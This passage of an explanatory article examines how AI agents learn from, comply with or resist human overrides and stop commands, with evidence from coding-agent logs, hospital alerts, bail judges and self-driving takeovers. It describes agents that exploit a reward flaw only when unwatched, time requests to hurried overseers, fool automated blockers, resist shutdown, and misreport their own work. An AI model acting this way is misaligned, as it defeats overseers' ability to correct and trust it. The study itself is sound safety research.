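| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No learning rule handles both the supervisor and the whisky correctly, because each replaces the agent's chosen action with another, and the rule treats them the same way. An agent whose rule ignores such changes won't learn to resist the off switch, but it also can't learn to avoid damaging itself.

A designer can handle both drunkenness and a supervisor's interventions correctly by choosing which to count as an override. If the training data record the move the drunken agent attempted instead of the random one it made, a Q-learning agent treats drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid whisky. The designer can still record the supervisor's interventions as changed actions. This works only if the change depends solely on the situation and the agent's choice there, which excludes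 a supervisor who inspects the agent's whole policy.

In a third test, the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one. It can do either task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the real task, the reward is 2 for doing it properly and 3 for exploiting the flaw. In the simulated task, the rewards are 0 and 1. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

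| Learning rule | Task chosen | In the simulation | In the real task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | +1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Behaves properly | Exploits the flaw | +3 |

Empirical Sarsa adapts by moving to where there is no supervisor. Evolution strategies produce an agent that behaves well during the check and badly afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the most desirable, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

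The proof that Q-learning ignores overrides assumes that the agent experiences every action in every situation again and again. If an overseer stops a certain deletion every time, the agent never observes its result, so the proof doesn't apply. Q-learning also still learns from the action taken during an override. When the overseer archives a folder, the agent credits archiving with whatever reward follows, but ignores the fact that she chose to step in.

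### Repeating the mistake

An agent that ignores her override can't learn from it that she objected. Suppose it cleans up the disk every evening and tries to delete her accounts. From Monday to Friday, she stops it. On Saturday she is away, and the agent deletes the accounts, for a loss of 20. In the tests with the flawed reward, the supervisor kept catching the Q-learning agent, and it went on trying the same thing.

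Ignoring overrides does less harm if the reward already reflects what the user wants. An agent that loses 20 points in training whenever it deletes something she needs can learn from that loss without learning from her stops. But people often step in because the reward is wrong or because they can't allow the bad outcome even once. The override may then be the only sign of the problem that the agent gets.

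Another advantage of ignoring overrides is that the agent doesn't come to rely on them. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who keeps a self-driving car on the road during training but won't be there afterwards. If the car expects her to correct it, it has less reason to avoid the edge. It avoids this problem by judging its steering as if nobody will intervene.

### Influencing the overseer's answer

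An agent that learns from overrides may gain by affecting when they happen. Armstrong and colleagues have studied this problem for agents that learn a reward function online, meaning while they are already acting to maximise it.

Suppose the overseer's answer determines the agent's goal. If she lets it delete a folder, its goal is to clear the disk, which it can do for a score of 10. If she stops it, its goal is to sort the files, which is harder and scores only 2. With a 50% chance of approval, its expected score is 6. The agent then notices that she approves 90% of requests when she is late for a meeting. By waiting until she is late to ask, it raises its expected score to 9.2, even though the folder and her need for it haven't changed.

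An agent that treats her answer as evidence about a fixed fact doesn't gain in this way. If she is so hurried that she approves everything, her approval is uninformative, and asking her is worth 4, the same as deleting the folder at once. If she has time to look and answers correctly, asking is worth 8, so the agent does best to ask when she can pay attention. This protection depends on how the agent models its overseer. If the agent gives a hurried yes the same weight as a careful one, it can again make itself more confident just by choosing when to ask.

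An agent can also influence an automated overseer. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a program learned from people which actions to block, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the program. Methods that penalise the agent for each override, as RLIF does for takeovers, need particular care because the agent can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by preventing the overseer from noticing bad behaviour.

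### A separate priority for the stop command

In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues argued that a shutdown command should work like an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. In their model, each possible action has two parts: whether the agent shuts down, and what it does about the task. If the value of each part is independent of the other, the total is a sum:

$$\text{total value}=\text{value of compliance}+\text{value of the task}$$

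The value of compliance has to depend on what the overseer said, so that shutting down is good if she ordered it and bad if she told the agent to stay on. To guarantee obedience, compliance must also be worth more than anything the agent could gain on the task by disobeying. For one folder, where the outcome ranges from −20 to +10, a bonus above 30 is enough. For 100 folders it must exceed 3,000, and for a task of unknown length no finite bonus is certain to be enough. An infinite bonus would also fail, because every obedient action would be infinitely good and the agent couldn't tell useful ones from useless ones.

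In their solution, the agent first rules out any action that disobeys the command, then chooses among the rest by their value for the task. This means that no gain on the task, however large, can outweigh the command.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the compliance rule into the agent and having it learn only the value of the task from people's choices. They show that an agent that has to learn both can go wrong if its data omit whether the person had ordered a shutdown. It learns to prefer whichever state, on or off, people chose more often. If they usually wanted it on, it will block a shutdown when someone orders one.

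They think absolute priority suits a stop command better than most moral rules. An agent that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. "Shut down when told" is clearer, and engineers can prepare for the consequences, as when a qualified pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. Without such preparation, the value of stopping depends on the task. An agent halfway through moving the only copy of a user's accounts needs a safe way to stop, which someone has to design in advance.

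The two-stage rule also gives the agent a reason to keep the overseer from ordering a stop, even though it would obey one. An agent that obeys every command satisfies the first stage whether or not she tells it to stop, so its preference depends on the second stage. There it expects +4 from the deletion if she says nothing and 0 if she stops it. In the model, the agent can't influence her command because she gives it before the agent acts, but outside the model it may be able to.

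### Obeying unconditionally and learning conditionally

An agent can accept these arguments and still treat compliance and learning differently. It could obey every stop without asking whether the stop was right, and use Bayes' rule only to decide what to propose next time. After the cautious overseer stops it, the agent would leave the folder alone even though it still expects +0.7 from deletion. It would also remember that deletion would have been good with 69% probability, and might offer to archive the next such folder.

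Unconditional obedience loses little in this example. With the cautious overseer, obeying every stop is worth an average of 3.6 per folder and ignoring them 4. But if the agent is wrong about her and she never makes a mistake, obeying is worth 8 and ignoring her 4. If these are the only two possibilities, obedience is better unless the agent is more than about 91% sure that she is the cautious one. An agent with a faulty model could easily be that sure, which is a reason for the designer to decide in advance instead of leaving the calculation to the agent.

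What the agent learns from an override matters as much as whether it learns. When a discerning overseer stops it from deleting a folder, it could learn that the deletion was probably bad for her. The expected utility of deleting a similar folder then falls to −14.5, whether or not she is watching. Or it could learn only that she stops it when it tries to delete such a folder. Deletion is then worth nothing to it while she watches, but as much as before when she leaves. Both agents leave the folder alone while she watches, so she can't tell them apart by observing them. A designer who wants the agent to learn what is bad for her can let overrides change its estimate of what she wants, but have it ignore the chance of being overridden when it plans, as Q-learning does.

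Even then, obedience requires some interpretation. A command to halt everything needs very little. But if the overseer stops one deletion and lets the agent carry on, the agent has to decide whether emptying the recycle bin would violate her command, and if its model of her is wrong, it may get that wrong too. The safest rule is to treat every stop as a complete halt until she says what may resume, but then an objection to deleting one of thirty folders also holds up the other 29.

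## Why people override coding agents

An agent can obey a stop without knowing the reason, but it has to guess the reason to learn from the stop. Logs of coding agents help check these guesses because they record what the agent was doing when the user stepped in and often what the user wrote next. The logs give a rough idea of how common each reason is, but they can't show whether the user was right to step in.

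### Reasons for interrupting

In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude read 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, along with the surrounding sessions, and group them by reason. The researchers then merged some similar groups by hand. The right-hand column of the table applies each reason to the agent about to delete a folder.

| Reason for interrupting | Share | What it could mean for the folder |
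|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | It holds the only copy of her accounts |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | The agent has been scanning the disk for ten minutes |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | The disk already has enough free space |
| The user wanted to take the next step herself | 7% | She would rather delete the folder herself |
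| The requirements changed | 5% | She now wants to archive old projects |

These reasons cover 68% of interruptions, and Anthropic doesn't list the rest.

In the last three rows (19% in total), the user had no complaint about the work so far. In another 17%, she objected to the pace or amount of work, which isn't a judgment of the folder. An agent that always concluded that its latest step was a mistake would be right about a third of the time if all the corrections but none of the unlisted reasons concerned that step, and just under two thirds of the time if all the unlisted reasons did too.

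Every row is consistent with stopping having been better, but only at that moment. A user who has enough free space today may want the same folder deleted next month. The idea that the user's own action was the right one applies most directly to the 7% who took the next step themselves. But Anthropic's examples of such steps are testing, deploying and committing code, which people may prefer to do themselves even if the agent would do them well.

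The listed reasons don't include the user being unsure. People who stop an agent to look at its work may be among the unlisted 32%, or Claude may have put them in another group. Someone who pauses the agent, reads a file and types "go on" leaves little text from which to infer a reason.

If an overseer sometimes stops the agent for reasons unrelated to the folder, each stop is weaker evidence against deleting it. A stop by the discerning overseer lowers the chance that the deletion is good from 80% to 18%. If 19% of her stops had unrelated reasons, the chance after a stop would be 30%, and deleting would have an expected utility of −11. If complaints about slowness also counted as unrelated, the chance would be 40% and the expected utility −7.9. Deletion would become worthwhile only if about 78% of her stops were unrelated. The agent should still leave the folder alone, but be less sure that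 she needs it.

### What developers say about their own overrides

Researchers can use surveys to check the reasons that a model infers from logs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they intervene. The most common answers were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

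These figures count developers who gave a reason, not interruptions, so they can't confirm Anthropic's percentages. But they suggest that people often object to the agent's direction, in which case abandoning only the latest command wouldn't address their objection.

Many people are especially reluctant to let coding agents delete files. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer agents' requests for permission. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 69% were less likely to allow an agent to delete files, and 23% said they would never allow it. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally.

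When a user refuses every deletion, the agent can conclude that she has a standing rule about who may delete files, but her refusal isn't evidence about the particular folder. The agent should stop proposing deletions to her and could instead give her a list of candidates for deletion.

The same interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. When people can only answer "no", the agent has to guess whether they are denying one action or ruling out a whole approach. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to let people say which they mean.

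### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Experienced users also trusted it to run without any manual approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Suppose over 100 turns a new user refuses four actions and interrupts five times, while an experienced user refuses none and interrupts nine times. Both have objected nine times, although the experienced user interrupted almost twice as often.

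Other possible explanations are that experienced users attempt harder tasks or have a better sense of when to step in. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so part of the change may come from people adjusting their settings. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

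The meaning of an interruption therefore depends on whether the agent needs approval to act. If the user approved a command before the agent ran it, her interruption probably concerns something she couldn't see in the request, such as the command's result or how long it is taking. If the agent runs without approval, interrupting is her only way to refuse an action before the turn ends, so an interruption may mean the same thing as a refusal.

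An agent can find it harder to tell which action a user objected to when the user is an expert. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, compared with about 12 for an expert. An "expert" here is someone who knows the task well, whether or not they have used Claude Code for long. If the user waits until the end to object to one action, and each action is equally likely to be the one, a guess is right 20% of the time after five actions and 8% of the time after 12.

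Approvals have become weak evidence that a user has considered the action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that they often do so out of habit. A third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code still often approve at least one type of action without looking closely.

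Refusals can still be informative when an overseer approves most requests without reading them. If the discerning overseer read only one deletion request in ten and approved the rest unread, she would approve about 98% of requests, close to the real figure. Each refusal would still be as strong evidence as if she had read every request. The same is true of stops by an overseer who watches only some deletions.

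### Objections after the agent has finished

Most objections come after the agent's turn. The current version of *SWE-chat*, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the data, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and wrote objections in 45.7%.

A small language model identified pushback and sorted it into corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work. Corrections included changes of mind, so the agent had not necessarily done anything wrong. On 100 messages that two people had labelled, the model correctly separated pushback from other messages 79% of the time and chose the right category 67% of the time. Its instructions told it to lean towards pushback when it was uncertain and the message contained words such as "undo" or "broken". If its error rate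 was the same across the whole dataset, the true share of pushback could be up to 21 percentage points higher or lower than measured.

People seem to change how they want something done more often than what they want. The most common type of user in *SWE-chat* kept the same goal throughout a session and gave the agent precise corrections. Users who changed their goal accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of other sessions. This roughly matches Anthropic's finding that changed requirements caused 5% of interruptions. So when a user objects without explaining why, an agent will usually do better to keep the goal and reconsider its method.

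Some people object to the agent's plan before it edits any code. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last recorded action was to leave planning mode, the point at which the user has a plan to read. That step makes up only 0.1% of all the agent's actions. In the folder case, she would be stopping the agent when it showed her the list of folders, so she could be objecting to any item on the list or to deleting folders at all.

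Users also override agents by discarding their work. Only 59.4% of the lines agents wrote ended up in the code users saved to their projects. Users deleted 29.8%, and agents replaced most of the rest themselves. The researchers checked 100 of the deletions, and 92 of the deleted passages did not reappear in any form, so users had rarely just moved or reworded them.

*SWE-chat* doesn't measure how many of these deletions came with a comment. Some probably followed a complaint, but a user who deletes code in her own editor doesn't need to tell the agent. An agent that learned only from messages would treat her silence as acceptance. A high survival rate can also be misleading. When agents wrote virtually all the code, 65% of their lines survived, but the researchers note that users may have examined those lines less closely.

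### What the agents had done

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for the problems behind developers' objections. They combined 5,785 sessions from the first release of *SWE-chat* with sessions from another logging tool, for a total of 20,574. They then used a language model to search for episodes where a developer corrected the agent or pushed back.

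The search produced 29,896 candidates, and a second check rejected almost half of them. In some, the model had flagged behaviour that the developer had not objected to. In others, it had attributed a problem to the agent without enough evidence in the log. Two experts reviewed a sample of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of the sample to be genuine. An episode could show more than one problem, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

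| Problem | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Built endless scrolling instead of numbered pages |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Announced that a feature worked when it still failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Broke existing tests |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | Blamed stored data for a fault in one file |
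| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | Took a question as permission to edit code |
| Ran a faulty command | 3% | Used the wrong file path |

When an overseer overrides an agent for violating an explicit constraint, the reason is already in the conversation. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of these violations to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. So an agent should reread its instructions before trying to infer a hidden preference. If the overseer wrote "keep everything from before 2020" and stops the agent from deleting a folder from 2018, the agent doesn't need to estimate how often she stops good deletions.

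In 44% of the cases where the agent misread the request, the developer had left a gap and the agent had filled it in a plausible way. These cases make up about 12% of all episodes. The correction gives the agent a detail it didn't have, so the agent should learn that detail without concluding that its method was poor.

Objections to a misreport differ from other objections because the user may have wanted exactly what the agent said it had done. For example, an agent might report that it has deleted a folder, and the user might reply that the folder is still there. If the agent interpreted this as a rejection of the deletion, it would learn the opposite of what the user meant.

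About 90% of the episodes wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust without damaging the system. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. A session was also more likely to have a problem if the previous session in the same repository had one (52%, compared with 34% otherwise). This may be because agents failed to carry corrections over between sessions, or because some projects are harder than others.

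These percentages describe developers' objections but can't show how often those objections were mistaken. A developer's pushback is part of the study's definition of a problem, so an action the developer wrongly rejected could count as the agent's failure.

### Replaying a session without the rejected actions

If users' rejections are a useful guide, an agent that avoids the rejected actions should serve the same users better than one that repeats them. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested a version of this prediction by replaying 89 recorded sessions.

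Researchers can't simply replay a recorded session with a new agent, because the user's replies may no longer make sense. For example, a complaint that the first agent saved its changes too early doesn't apply to an agent that waits. *SWE-WhatIf* therefore uses language models to build a simulated user from the recording, with a list of what the original user wanted, what would satisfy her and what prompted each request. After each of the new agent's turns, the simulated user compares the agent's work with this list and writes a reply.

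The researchers ran two versions of the same coding agent on each session. One had instructions to repeat the actions that the real user had pushed back on, and the other had instructions to avoid them. Each version ran twice per session, and its score combined success with the number of messages that the simulated user had to send:

$$\text{score}=s\times\frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1}$$

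Here s is the share of the user's goals that the agent met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If the real user sent four messages, an agent that meets 80% of the goals scores 80% when the simulated user also sends four, but only 50% when the simulated user has to send seven.

The agent that avoided the rejected actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. It came out ahead in 52 sessions and behind in 23. This gives some support to reading a rejection as only "not this", since knowing only what to avoid can help. But the avoiding agent knew from the start what the user would reject, whereas a real agent learns this only after the user objects. Each comparison also stayed within a single session, so the test doesn't show whether a rejection helps predict what the user will want in the next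 task.

More seriously, the experiment tested the simulator. Kim and colleagues assumed that a faithful simulated user should favour the avoiding agent, and took the result as evidence that theirs was faithful. Using the same result to prove that avoidance benefits real people would be circular. The simulated user was built from the original objections, so an agent that repeats the rejected actions is likely to provoke them again, and each extra message lowers the agent's score. With three rival simulators, the avoiding agent won between 51% and 56% of comparisons, which could have been chance.

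The simulated users also behaved differently from the real ones. In 52% of the replays, they asked for work the real user had never requested. They accepted anything the real user hadn't objected to, and they couldn't object to new kinds of mistakes. In a separate study, 16 people read replays of their own sessions and said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

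### What the logs leave out

Logs may omit the most complete rejections. *SWE-chat* collects only sessions that users link to saved code, so it misses those in which the user abandoned everything the agent produced. The sessions it did collect had an average success rating of 73 out of 100. *SWE-chat* estimates that the average would fall to 66 if abandoned sessions, rated zero, made up 10% of all sessions, and to 51 if they made up 30%.

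Novices may be especially likely to leave without correcting the agent. Anthropic found that when Claude Code sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of their sessions without any code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. An agent that learned only from explicit corrections would therefore get less feedback from the people it had helped least.

Tang and colleagues count only problems that developers mentioned in the conversation. People tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction, but they may fix a small bug themselves without mentioning it. Violated constraints therefore probably make up less of the total than the 38% found in the study, and faulty code probably makes up more than the study found.

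The users aren't typical either. Both *SWE-chat* and the study by Tang and colleagues rely on developers who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions in *SWE-chat* come from the logging company's own repository. Anthropic's data include people who didn't publish their sessions, but cover only one company's product. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, while *SWE-chat* found the reverse. Software is also unusually easy to check, because a developer can run a test and see it fail, whereas someone tidying a disk may not notice a missing folder for a year.

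The causes are the least certain part of all these studies, because the researchers had to infer them from text. In the study by Tang and colleagues, two human experts agreed on the cause of an episode only 65% of the time, and the model matched their final answer 72% of the time. The model identified no cause in 27% of all episodes and in about half of the episodes with faulty code. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions behind their figures.

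## How often overrides turn out to be right in hospitals, courts and self-driving cars

Logs of coding agents record what users objected to, but seldom whether the users were right. In some other fields, people can check whether an override was right. Experts can review a doctor's decision to dismiss a warning, economists can compare judges' decisions with what defendants did next, and a car company can simulate what its car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

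Most of the hospital studies report the share of overrides that were right, which depends on how often the machine is wrong as well as on the person's judgement. The discerning overseer, who stops 90% of bad deletions and 5% of good ones, is right in 82% of her stops when 20% of the proposed deletions are bad. If a better agent made only 2% of them bad, she would be right in 27% of her stops, although her judgement would be the same.

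### Doctors and medication alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may interrupt with an alert, for instance because the patient's record lists an allergy. The doctor can change the order or override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. This override lets an action go ahead instead of stopping it, but a person is still rejecting a machine's advice. Reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, then check the patient's record to decide whether the override was right.

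Their verdicts vary widely with the type of alert. The table's drug interaction figures come from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which reviewed overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode the most alerts, so other clinicians' overrides may be right more often. The last row is based on only 21 overrides.

| Alert | Share overridden | Share of reviewed overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|
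| Drug allergy, outpatients | 77% | 92% |
| Poor kidney function, outpatients | 78% | 12% |
| Drug interaction, primary care | 60% | 68% |
| Drug unsuitable for an older patient, intensive care | 2% | 14% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but their overrides were usually right for allergy alerts and usually wrong for kidney alerts. If a stop were right as often as the allergy overrides, deleting the folder after the stop would have an expected utility of −17.6, but if it were right only as often as the kidney overrides, deleting would still be worth +6.4.

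The reviewers' verdicts were also somewhat related to what happened to patients. In intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, patients had a definite or possible drug injury after 16.5 of every 100 overrides judged wrong, compared with 2.7 of every 100 judged right. Nearly all of these injuries could have had another cause.

Overrides can be right without being informative. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) report that clinicians overrode 81% of allergy warnings for hospital patients, and that reviewers agreed with more than 96% of the overrides. The overrides that reviewers agreed with make up at least 78% of all the warnings, so a doctor who dismissed every warning unread would have been right at least that often.

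Some doctors may override almost every alert, whatever it says. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.9%. In 70.3% of all alerts, the patient had received the drug before, which suggests that the patient could tolerate it. The share was the same among overridden alerts, so knowing that an alert was overridden didn't help predict whether the patient had received the drug before. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

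The reasons physicians gave for overriding alerts were not much help either. The most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but physicians told the researchers that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress 52–70% of the alerts, but warn that habitual overriding makes it hard to tell how many it could suppress safely.

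How firmly the software interrupts people also affects what they do. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital assigned different problems to each level, so the format alone doesn't explain the gap. But an agent that counted ignored reminders as considered rejections would badly misjudge the quality of its advice.

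Studies that review only overrides can't show how much bad advice people accept. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* measured this in 16 Kenyan clinics, where a language model built into the medical records advised clinicians in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. Of these recommendations, 67 reached the final notes, so the clinicians kept out about 42%. They left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits, although the model's guidance followed local guidelines in 99%. Some of those notes may already have been good enough, so leaving them unchanged wasn't necessarily a rejection. Still, these figures don't show that the clinicians rejected harmful advice more readily than good advice.

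### Angry comments and broken alerts

An override can reveal a fault in the software if the clinician writes down what was wrong. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, read comments that clinicians at a Boston hospital group typed when they overrode alerts. Of the 282 alert rules that had fired, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers compared samples of the comments with patients' records and the logic of each rule. They found that 62 rules were broken, meaning they had fired at least once when, by their own logic, they shouldn't have. Another 13 had failed to account for something important in a patient's record.

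One of the broken rules recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who weren't taking one. It also fired for patients on carvedilol, which is a beta blocker, because the drug database listed carvedilol in a separate class. One clinician wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Another rule warned of low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. After the hospital group corrected that rule, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

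The researchers then tested ways to find faulty rules without reading every comment. Of the 20 rules that clinicians commented on most often, only 8 had a fault, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected from a random choice. Of the 20 rules with the highest share of comments containing angry or frustrated language, 16 had a fault. A trained text classifier found 17. The researchers had built their list of angry expressions from the same comments, so it might work less well elsewhere. But for an agent with a similar record, the wording of complaints is likely to be a better guide than their number.

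A clear complaint can also be wrong. When clinicians chose "inaccurate warning" as their reason for an override, reviewers agreed with them in 40 of 48 cases for drug allergies but in none of 15 for drug interactions. Aaron and colleagues avoided this problem by treating comments as a reason to inspect a rule and then looking for the fault themselves. In *Why do users override alerts?* (2024), Liu, McCoy and colleagues later tested whether a language model can summarise such comments to help improve alerts.

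Sometimes an override reflects a problem with how people work together. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found that 11 of about 1,500 interrupting alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One reminded doctors to verify a patient's medications and fired if a doctor started before the pharmacist had finished. The doctor was right to dismiss it then, but the medications still needed checking.

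Overrides of another alert, which warned that a patient wasn't under the right infection precautions, rose sharply in April 2023. The technical team found no errors in the alert's logic and no recent changes to it. Staff identified several causes, one of which was that the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time. Similarly, an agent's overseer might start blocking more deletions because her company has changed its rules on keeping records, even though neither she nor the agent has become less reliable.

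### Judges and risk scores

Bail judges decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial. In one large city in the eastern United States, an algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention, but the judge can override it. The judge's legal task is to release most people while limiting misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 of the city's judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

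A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about who is risky or because she wants to release more or fewer people overall. To isolate the first reason, the researchers compare her with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 83% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 83% with the lowest scores. Her effect on accuracy is

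$$\Delta M = M_{\text{judge}} - M_{\text{algorithm}}$$

where each M is the misconduct rate among the people released. A positive difference means that her overrides made the decisions less accurate.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done. Outcomes are missing in the same way when an overseer stops a deletion. The researchers estimate the missing outcomes using the court's almost random assignment of judges among cases from the same time and shift, which means that each judge sees similar defendants. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among her defendants would be a good estimate for the whole population. Few judges are that lenient, so the researchers plot the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate and extend the trend to 100%, which gives an estimated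 misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeat the calculation for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done at every release rate.

They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, higher than the estimated rate if the judges had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free.

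The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it no less often than the rest, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience didn't distinguish them either. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers found no characteristic that clearly explained why some judges did better.

How judges used private information did seem to matter. This information consisted of facts that the judges had but the algorithm didn't use, such as a report's mention that a defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness. To test the value of such facts, the researchers trained a second algorithm to predict judges' decisions from only the information available to the original one. The better judges outperformed this imitation, which suggests that their private information helped. The others did worse than their imitation,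 so whatever they added made their decisions less accurate.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

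An agent therefore can't conclude that an override is right just because its overseer has information it lacks. An overseer who knows that a folder belonged to a former colleague might stop the agent from deleting it because she remembers what he kept there, or because she recently heard about another company losing its files. The agent can't see either reason, but only the first is evidence about the folder.

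These results may not extend to judges who have more information. In this city, judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, and hearings lasted less than five minutes. The method also assumes that the researchers measured what judges are supposed to care about, though they found similar results when they counted only violent crime or weighted each type of misconduct by its social cost. In child welfare, by contrast, call workers were often able to override a risk score appropriately when the software had miscalculated it.

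A judge can also override recommendations more or less often without becoming more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate, while misconduct rates changed little.

### Takeovers that may not have been needed

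Companies that test self-driving cars put a trained operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. From 2014, California required them to report these takeovers, known as disengagements, every year. The reports covered the miles driven and the cases where the operator took control because of a technology failure or another concern, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

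Suppose two companies have identical cars. One tells its operators to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they take over 20 times in 100,000 miles. The other tells its operators to wait for clear danger, and they take over twice in the same distance. The first company's car looks ten times worse because its operators are more careful. Companies also tested in different places and conditions, and their figures left out tests on private roads, outside California and in simulation.

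Accounts differ even on which disengagements California counted. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of the self-driving mode, including precautionary and routine ones. But Waymo, a self-driving car company, wrote in 2020 that the state's definition covered only certain disengagements relevant to safety.

In that account, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo tests whether a takeover prevented a collision. The method is called counterfactual simulation, because it estimates what would have happened if the operator had done nothing:

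1. Engineers give the car's driving software its recorded position, speed and sensor data from the moment of the takeover, and simulate its next few seconds.
2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, they simulate how that road user would have braked or swerved in response.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate how serious the collision would have been.

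The third step is needed because the takeover affects other people's behaviour. In Waymo's example, the car slows down for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, so the operator takes over and speeds up again, and the driver behind never has to brake. If the simulation slowed Waymo's car but left the other driver's movements unchanged, it would show a crash that the driver would probably have avoided.

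More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in the simulation. The simulation showed 29 contacts that takeovers had apparently prevented over 6.1 million miles driven with operators in 2019. Waymo's cars had 18 actual contacts in the same data, which also include 65,000 miles without an operator. Five of the eight most serious events, those severe enough to set off an airbag, occurred only in simulation.

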